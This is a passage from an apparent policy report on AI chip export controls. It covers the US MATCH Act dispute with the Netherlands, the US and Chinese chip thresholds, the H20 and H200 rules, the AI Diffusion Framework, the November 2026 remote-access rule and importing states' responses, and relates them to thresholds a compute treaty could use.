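The sponsors' text concedes that a negotiated agreement, helped by "positive incentives", would be the best and most lasting solution. But it requires officials only to assess such incentives and describe them to Congress, while it makes the penalty for failure mandatory.

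### Dutch objections and Japan's position

The Dutch government's main complaint about the US MATCH Act is about who decides. *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" in November 2026. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far" and would put Europe at a disadvantage. He said the Netherlands would ask the American government not to enforce the bill if Congress passed it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December.

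Other Europeans backed the Dutch. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU shared the goal of preventing misuse of advanced technology, but that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". France's trade minister said all the EU's instruments remained available. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that Brussels was preparing for a possible trade confrontation.

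*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That is most of what the company sells in China, and existing foreign-owned factories are exempt, so the figure is best read as an upper limit. The ban on servicing would affect a business that brought ASML €8.19 billion worldwide in 2025. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is a familiar argument that denial rules can increase foreign availability over time.

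Japan's position is less clear. The bill would affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, and Japan would face the same deadline as the Netherlands, yet its government has not led a comparable public campaign. It may prefer to negotiate quietly, as it did in 2023. Japan's control list is longer than the original Dutch one but, unlike the bill, does not ban sales and servicing at named companies' factories, so Japan would also have to change its rules.

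The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, and a stronger version went into a package of changes to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the act. This greatly improved its chances, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Sjoerdsma made its removal from the defence bill the Netherlands' first priority. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures, which Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays as a significant endorsement.

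Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the proposal too broad and thought it might be delayed until the next year if Congress could not amend it in time. He still expected enough support for further restrictions on China. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against the bill.

### Agreement without a common list

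The three governments agreed on a purpose but never adopted a common list or licensing policy. Each wrote rules under its own law. This let them act within months and without Russia's consent at Wassenaar, but it also left them without a shared standard for deciding whether each had done enough. The MATCH Act would set one, "the same practical effect", and have American officials decide whether it had been met.

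American pressure better explains where the allies drew the lines than why they cooperated at all. The Netherlands had blocked EUV sales to China three years before the October 2022 rules, and Dutch and EU leaders say they share the security concern. But when the Netherlands first controlled immersion machines, it left out the NXT:1980i, and it added that machine only after the United States had claimed authority over it. As a tool-making state, the Netherlands preferred narrow controls, but the leading state had the power to get them widened.

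This method would work less well for a treaty that included China. The United States could press the Dutch and Japanese because they are its allies and their toolmakers need American parts. China is a rival, so the earlier objection to letting the leading state judge compliance applies in full. The parties also could not repeat the secrecy of January 2023, because under a coverage rule each must know exactly which chips it and its rivals have to declare.

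A treaty could still borrow the idea of judging national rules by their effect, if a body that all parties trusted did the judging. Tool-making states would have strong reasons to ask for a seat on that body. Their export records could help inspectors find undeclared chip factories, and the dispute over the MATCH Act is a recent example of what can happen when another government decides whether their controls are good enough.

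## The United States and China set thresholds against each other

The Dutch and Japanese governments could negotiate with Washington over which tools to restrict, but China had no say in the American chip threshold. China responded with its own rules on which chips its companies may buy and what they may sell abroad. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on its own chips, but their rules show where a leading state and a state behind it set limits when each decides alone.

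### The American tests of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090, which covered chips that met two conditions. A chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions, with links of 600 gigabytes per second and a product of 4,992, while the H100 met them easily.

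The Bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Exporters needed a licence to sell these chips to China, and officials would normally refuse one. The Bureau described the control as unilateral and promised to replace it if an international export control group adopted one for the same technology.

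The same rule set a far lower threshold for Iran, Syria and North Korea, at 8 trillion operations per second or a data transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second. For 8-bit operations, 8 trillion per second is a TPP of 64. The United States already had broad sanctions on all three countries, which is enough to explain the difference. The low threshold also fits the reasoning about foreign availability, since none of the three makes chips that could replace American ones.

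The H800 escaped this test because Nvidia had slowed its links to 400 gigabytes per second, and the A800, a version of the A100, escaped it in the same way. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the connection test with the present combination of TPP and performance density. According to Export Compliance Daily, the Bureau wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training AI with military applications. It added the density test "to preempt future workarounds", according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. Splitting an H100 into four chips, as in the earlier example, would be such a workaround.

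The new test also covered some gaming chips and less powerful data-centre chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this went beyond the chips needed to train frontier models. For some chips just under the main limit, exporters only had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368. It uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die, so its performance density is about 2.9. The chip therefore fell 32 points below one condition's TPP threshold and 0.3 points below another's density threshold. Since the Bureau no longer limited connection speed, Nvidia could restore the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. The list did not limit memory speed either, so Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100.

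The table shows how the American rules classify seven chips, including some that makers released after the earlier tests.

| Chip | TPP | October 2022 test | October 2023 test | Policy for China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Outside | Outside | Outside the list, but see below |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | Covered | Covered | Below the new limits |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | Outside | Covered | Below the new limits, but no sales allowance |
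| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | Covered | Covered | Below the new limits |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Covered | Covered | Below the new limits |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | Covered | Covered | Below the new limits |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | Covered | Covered | Presumption of denial |

### The H20 and a limit without a number

The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 without changing the control list. Nvidia told investors that the government had sent it a letter requiring a licence for exports to China of the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. The stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The letter covered the two features that the 2023 test had not limited, but it used the H20 as the standard and set no general performance level.

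The restriction lasted a few months in practice. In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to a trade agreement under which China would supply rare-earth magnets.

### The American threshold applied to Huawei's chips

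In May 2025 the United States also used 3A090 against chips designed in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item they know is connected to a violation of American export rules. The Bureau presumed that the three Ascend chips were connected to such a violation, and warned companies in the United States and abroad that using them without permission could lead to fines or imprisonment.

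The Bureau reasoned that a Chinese chip above the threshold had probably needed an American licence when the designer sent the design files to the factory, and again when the factory sent back the finished chips. The foreign direct product rule probably covered both steps. Huawei's presence on an American blacklist could create a further violation. The Bureau made an exception for companies that obtained a chip only to analyse its capabilities.

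U.S. restrictions on Huawei's Ascend chips depend on how a chip was made as well as how powerful it is. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* notes that the original Ascend 910 is not on the U.S. list, because Huawei bought it legally from TSMC in 2019 and 2020.

When the United States warned customers away from Huawei, it applied the threshold to China's own chips. This is the closest it has come to a coverage rule for China, but American chips of the same power face no similar limit at home. China could accept the TPP formula in a treaty and still distrust a threshold of 4,800, because the United States has already used that threshold against Huawei.

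### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, as JD Supra records. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It left the 3A090 threshold where it was and added a second line above it. Officials now consider applications case by case for chips that meet both of these conditions:

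- a TPP below 21,000
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second

The limits are close to the specifications of existing American products. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre contractor Introl, gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800, which is 1% below the first limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nine months earlier, a bandwidth of 4,000 had been enough for the H20 to require a special licence.

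The rule also caps the total TPP of a product sold to China at half the total TPP of the same product that the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could sell up to 500,000 to China. A chip made only for China, as the H800 was, would have no American sales and therefore no allowance. This prevents Nvidia from repeating the method it had used twice, as long as officials treat a Chinese version as a separate product.

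The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise supply American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its users, and no military user may have access, even remotely. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory tests a sample to confirm its TPP, memory bandwidth and connection speed. A treaty would need similar tests to check declared chips, but China would be very unlikely to accept laboratories that must be headquartered in the United States and that the Bureau can disqualify for any reason.

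The Bureau said it aimed to preserve American leadership in AI and ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed America's. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a Bureau press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists benefiting American taxpayers as another aim. The government collects the 25% as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government chose an import tariff.

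### China's limits on buying American chips

China had begun to discourage purchases of American chips well before the H200 rule. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that its planning agency was advising companies to use chips in new data centres that met energy-efficiency requirements, which the H20 did not. The H20 performs about 0.37 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, compared with 1.4 for the H100. Nvidia had cut the chip's arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's to get under the American limit, but the H20 still uses more than half as much power. Such a requirement most disadvantages chips slowed down by an American rule, although it appears neutral, and Huawei's chips do better on it.

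Later measures singled out foreign chips more explicitly. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. The Financial Times reported in September that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, and Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use domestic chips. As reported, these instructions depended on who made the chip, not on a performance threshold. China conveyed much of this policy in private, so it is harder to tell which instructions still apply than it would be with published rules.

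China then rationed the H200 too. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted in January 2026 that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought China was rejecting the chip and outwitting American strategy. By July the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). China approved the first imports in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. The American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the Chinese mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

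AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the fullest account of the outcome. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of the reported maximum. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume, but she did not explain why.

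Around 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Measured by TPP, they are equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Most of these chips cannot be included in Nvidia's quarterly figure of $2.4 billion, because that would be only $4,000 per chip, far below the price of an H200.

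The two governments' rules may explain why the chips were in Hong Kong. China wanted most of them kept off the mainland, while the United States still presumes it will deny export licenses for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Hong Kong is outside the mainland, but American export law treats it as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so chips could go there without breaking either rule.

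Chinese companies also had other sources of chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of that gap has legitimate causes, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But if the estimate is even roughly right, Beijing could refuse H200s with less harm to China than the official sales suggest.

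### China's limits on what it sells

China's export controls rely more on its position in materials than on its position in chips. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned, in principle, sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. The ban set no performance level either.

China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 did set numerical thresholds. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), some goods made abroad would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The comparable American rule usually starts at 25%. Officials would have decided case by case on exports for making logic chips "at 14 nanometers or below" or memory chips with at least 256 layers, as China Daily quotes the rules. The same would have applied to exports for the equipment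 and materials used to make such chips, and for AI research with potential military uses. The Ministry said that foreign organisations had passed Chinese materials to military users.

China's threshold for logic chips is almost identical to the one in the American controls on China, which starts at 16 or 14 nanometres. For memory, the American rule of October 2022 started at 128 layers, half the Chinese figure, although Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* calls both levels almost identical to the American ones. The logic threshold would cover the factories that make nearly all leading AI chips, mainly TSMC's, and would affect Nvidia through them. Chinese chipmakers that buy rare earths at home would not need an export licence, even to make chips of the same generation.

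The draft of October 2026 would control exports of China's own technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 14 additions to the list of prohibited exports and 26 to the restricted list, 23 of them in AI. They include methods for designing 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips, which have several pieces of silicon placed side by side or stacked. Global Times identifies these by type of design and gives no performance level. Almost every leading accelerator uses such a design, but the controls would apply to Chinese know-how leaving the country, so they would mainly affect Chinese designers and their foreign partners.

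The draft would also restrict technology for computing clusters and the overseas deployment of some AI models, though not access to them through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and not aimed at any country. Chinese analysts told Global Times that China now exports technology as well as importing it. A following state with some advanced technology of its own thus also has reasons to adopt denial rules.

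### The truce and the talks of 2026

Both governments have suspended some of their measures under a trade truce that began in November 2025. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which would extend export restrictions from blacklisted companies to firms they own.

| Measure | Government | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule of September 2025 | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
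| Rare-earth rules of October 2025 | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Draft controls on 23 AI technologies | China | Still a draft, but exporters have had to register some transfers since 16 October 2026 |

The dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports the registration requirement.

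The Affiliates Rule and the rare-earth rules appeared within ten days of each other in 2025, and their suspensions now end on the same day. The two governments can evidently suspend rules at the same time, but they extended these suspensions by only two months. The truce did not suspend 3A090. In November 2026, while the truce was in force, the United States tightened its controls again with a rule on third countries and remote access. That rule also made it harder for chip factories to show that a chip ordered by an unapproved designer is below the threshold, according to Morrison Foerster.

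Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before late November and planned to meet again at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). AsiaOne reports that the negotiations behind the extensions were aimed at a lasting trade deal, and mentions no limit on AI computing. The H200 arrangement, which AsiaOne calls an agreement the two governments negotiated, concerned how many chips China could buy. A coverage treaty would also have to settle how many chips each country could own or what it could do with them.

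### Whether the American limit follows China's chips

In the worked example, the leader raises its denial threshold as the follower's chips improve. The next table shows the most powerful Nvidia data-centre chip that American rules allowed Chinese companies to buy, alongside Huawei's leading chip at the time. The 910B figure is approximate because versions of the chip differ.

| Period | Nvidia chip | TPP | Huawei chip | TPP |
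|---|---|---|---|---|
| After October 2022 | H800 | 15,800 | Ascend 910 | 4,100 |
| After October 2023 | H20 | 2,400 | Ascend 910B | About 5,000 |
| April to July 2025 | Less capable than the H20 | – | Ascend 910C | 12,800 |
| From August 2025 | H20 | 2,400 | Ascend 910C | 12,800 |
| Since January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,800 | Ascend 910C | 12,800 |

While Huawei's best chip became about three times as powerful, the American limit fell in 2023 and again in April 2025, then returned in 2026 to roughly the level of the H800. The direction of the 2026 change fits the prediction, as well as Lutnick's remark about staying one step ahead of China. But the new limit of 21,000 TPP is 64% above the 910C's TPP. A leader that only wanted to win back sales where China already had its own chips could have set the limit at about 13,000, which would have kept the H200 out.

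Nvidia's product designs are a simpler explanation for the two reductions. Each reduction followed a product designed to fit just outside the existing rule, and the official reasons concerned what such products could do. Improvements in Huawei's chips had no visible influence. Treaty drafters should expect companies in every participating state to design products that fit just outside any threshold the treaty sets.

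Revenue is a weak explanation for the increase. A 25% charge on $2.4 billion of quarterly sales would bring in about $600 million, a tiny amount for the American government, and sales of more powerful chips would have brought in more. The money mattered far more to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months before the decision, according to AsiaOne. This helps explain why the new limit includes a current product from each of the two main American suppliers.

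Bargaining over rare earths explains the timing better. The United States allowed H20 sales again after an agreement on magnets, and Trump allowed H200 sales after the summit with Xi at which China suspended its new rare-earth rules. But China then refused most of the H200s, so they were probably not a concession it badly wanted. China may have valued the option to buy them, or the American government may have overestimated their value to China.

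The change of president in January 2025 only partly explains the changes in US limits. The Biden administration made the rules of 2022 and 2023, and both major relaxations came under Trump. But Trump's government also restricted the H20, lifted that restriction within months and tightened the rules again in November 2026, although the two countries' chip industries changed little in that time.

China's behaviour fits the worked example less well. The follower in that example wants as much computing power as possible outside the limits, but Beijing turned away chips that could have added about 30% to the country's computing power at the end of 2025. AsiaOne attributes this to China's wish to depend less on American technology. In treaty talks, China might therefore care more about how a threshold treats the chips it expects to make than about the ones it already owns. If so, an offer that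 exempted imported H200s but covered the next Ascend chip would be worth less to China than one would expect from its current stock.

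## Countries that import all their AI chips

A state that makes no accelerators cannot turn away American H200s as China could, because it has no domestic alternative like Huawei's. When a supplier's government applies a denial threshold to such a state, it decides which chips the state can buy, how many and on what conditions. The importing state has little to offer in return except its market, cheap electricity, sites for data centres, minerals or its vote in international organisations. In July 2026 an Indonesian deputy minister described Indonesia as "nowhere" in the AI supply chain and accused others of using their control of essential technology as a weapon, according to Juwita's *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says* (2026).

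### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide terms for AI exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). The performance threshold was the same for every country, but countries could import different amounts of computing power in chips above it.

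The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without restriction. Adversaries such as China could buy almost none, as before. Nearly all other countries fell into a middle group, with a cap on what each could import through 2027. The main limits for the middle group were as follows:

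| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap after an agreement with the United States | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved local company, over two years | About 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The caps limited total computing power, so a country could buy fewer chips if it chose newer ones. A cap of 790 million TPP allowed 50,000 H100s but only about 13,000 B300s. That cap amounts to 0.3% of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world's AI computing power in 2026.

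Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, so a university could still buy a cluster. Larger buyers could apply to become approved operators. To qualify, a company based in the middle group had to make verifiable commitments on physical and computer security, and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. An approved company's imports no longer counted towards the national cap.

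American cloud companies could obtain a broader approval that covered most countries. To keep it, they had to hold at least half of their computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any single country in the middle group. These conditions were closer to a coverage rule than other American export controls were, because they restricted where American companies could put their own chips. But they did not limit the companies' total computing power.

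### Objections and withdrawal

The framework split the European Union, placing ten member states in the allied group and 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle group. On the day the rule appeared, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the restrictions on some member states and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also criticised the decision.

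The caps could have interfered with the European Commission's February 2025 proposal for several "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. A gigafactory in Poland would have needed at least twice as many chips as the country's basic cap allowed, so its operator would have had to obtain special approval.

India was in the middle group too, along with many NATO members. The Carnegie Endowment warned that other nations might see the framework as coercion, although it would directly affect only the few countries able to build large AI data centres. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against it. Industry critics argued that importing states would turn to Chinese suppliers. Biden officials replied that there was no evidence China could export many AI chips. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced chips. Its small output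 since then supports the officials' doubts about how many chips China could export.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The importing states got what they wanted, but so did Nvidia and Oracle, and a new president had taken office. The decision is therefore weak evidence that importing states could change an American rule by themselves.

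### The rule of November 2026

After the framework collapsed, it was still unclear who could rent American chips abroad. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore use a foreign data centre to rent chips that it could not buy. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), the Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, but this applied to chips sent to them, not to chips they rented.

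The November rule narrowed this gap by limiting Chinese companies to 12 million TPP of computing power, which 200 B300s would use up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Operators cannot escape the limit by splitting the chips between buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. The limit also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after importing the chips. Morrison Foerster notes that operators that already exceeded the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. A data centre in an importing state must therefore find out who ultimately owns its customers, even if its chips never leave the building.

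The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even when no Chinese company is involved. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The exemption for buyers with an American parent company puts local firms at a disadvantage. Google can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment, while a Malaysian company that wants the same chips for the same purpose has to apply for a licence. Raising the performance threshold would help the Malaysian company only if the chips it wanted fell below the new threshold, whereas ending the distinction by nationality would help it wherever the threshold was set.

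Nvidia then went further than the rule required. In late November its manufacturing partners, including Dell and Supermicro, told customers that Nvidia was not allowing server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. An importing state can therefore lose its supply through a company's decision even when the law still permits sales. The United States had also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. Megaspeed denies doing so.

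### Responses from Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil

A Singapore government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could help the United States check how companies there used AI chips (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). The two governments soon agreed to work on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026).

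Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said the rule could create short-term uncertainty but that companies could still get licences. She promised a common position across the government, stronger checks on data centres and talks with Washington. Operators would have to know who their customers were and what they used the computers for. On 1 December the American official Jacob Helberg said only trusted partners would keep their access to American technology, and offered to work with Indonesia and Singapore on secure exports, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026).

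Malaysia has more to lose from a prolonged halt because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to follow US chip rules and promised to inform all 117 approved data centre projects once the requirements were clear, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had illegally re-exported chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that by December he was asking Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips, because Malaysia lacked the records it needed to enforce the American rule.

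Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States, because "we have no other choice" if the industry was to advance. But Malaysia would reject any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from making chips there for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's changes does not include the export condition, so that condition may come from separate negotiations with Washington.

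Brazil's government began by assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports, as Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reports. The rule could affect a supercomputer that the federal government wants to buy and private data centres that it is encouraging with tax incentives, according to Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule includes no explanation of why Brazil is on a list with four Southeast Asian countries. The article suggests that the reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre. This is plausible because TikTok's parent company is Chinese, but the American government has not confirmed it.

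These responses suggest that importing states can also trade help with inspections. The United States can refuse to sell chips, but once they are in Johor or Jakarta, the US government needs local officials to inspect the data centre and question its customers. A coverage treaty would need the same help for every large data centre. Malaysia's request for importers' names also shows that the supplying country would first have to share its sales records.

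### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had more to offer than most importing states. The United States had required licences for exports of advanced chips to both since 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment, after months of negotiations, the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and formed a partnership with Microsoft in exchange for Nvidia chips. The Biden administration considered it too slow to negotiate such deals country by country, which was one reason for the Diffusion Framework.

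President Trump returned to individual agreements. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a plan for AI data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as their own and to tighten their rules against diversion. Saudi Arabia also promised large investments in the United States.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. At the B300's 60,000 TPP per chip, each company could receive 2.1 billion TPP, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2.7 times the basic national cap under the Diffusion Framework, though G42 could have bought more than that if it had been approved under the framework.

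The Gulf states secured their chip deals with the United States by offering money and electricity and by distancing themselves from Chinese suppliers. Few other importing states could make a similar offer, so bilateral deals favour rich states. Even with these deals, the Gulf states still need American licences under the November 2026 rule, and Washington can tighten the conditions for future chips. A treaty could give them firmer rights, but they would have to accept the same terms as states with far less to offer.

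### The UN resolution on peaceful uses

States that dislike supplier groups have raised the issue at the United Nations, where each country has one vote. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/234, proposed by China, on cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The Assembly expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and urged governments to drop restrictions incompatible with their treaty obligations. It also asked them to keep their commitments against the spread of weapons.

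The resolution passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, so only about 40% of the UN's 193 members supported it. The United States and EU members voted against it, as did many other members of the supplier groups. A follow-up in December 2022, resolution 77/96, divided the Assembly again.

China's sponsorship makes the vote an uncertain measure of what importing states think. China was a target of Western export controls, and some governments may have voted for or against China more than on the text. The resolution also dealt generally with goods that have both civilian and military uses, and set no threshold for any of them.

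The Assembly agreed more easily when a resolution did not directly challenge export controls. In July 2024 it adopted without a vote another Chinese proposal, which called for helping developing countries build their AI capacity. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and the United States did not object. Governments thus widely accept that poorer countries should have more access to AI, but they disagree about whether suppliers may choose who gets the hardware.

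### Calls for access since 2025

India has made computing power part of its case for wider access to AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance must include access for all, and listed computing power first among the resources that developing countries lack. When India hosted the next summit a year later, "democratizing AI resources" was one of its themes. India was also building a shared pool of processors for researchers and start-ups, with about 38,000 in place by late 2025. Almost all of India's AI chips come from abroad, so its plans depend on its suppliers' policies.

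Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva argued at the BRICS summit in July 2025 that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries. The group, which also includes China, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, called for the UN to have the central role in governing AI and for developing countries to have access to it. China trails the leading chip producers but has its own chips to sell, so the joint statement does not show that the members that import their chips would choose the same threshold as China.

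### Do importing states want a high threshold?

Under a denial rule, an importing state has an obvious reason to want a high threshold, because it can then buy more chips without a licence. It does not follow that the same state would want a high threshold in a treaty. The importer in the worked example benefits from a coverage threshold of 20,000 TPP because it owns only older chips, at 16,000. But the Gulf states are buying chips of about 60,000 TPP, and new commercial data centres elsewhere also want the latest models. If the importer in the example instead owns only the leader's newest chips, at 36,000 TPP, its scores with the original common benefit change as follows:

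| The importer's chips | 20,000 | 14,000 | 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 TPP | 40 | 3 | 50 |
| 36,000 TPP | −43 | 3 | 50 |

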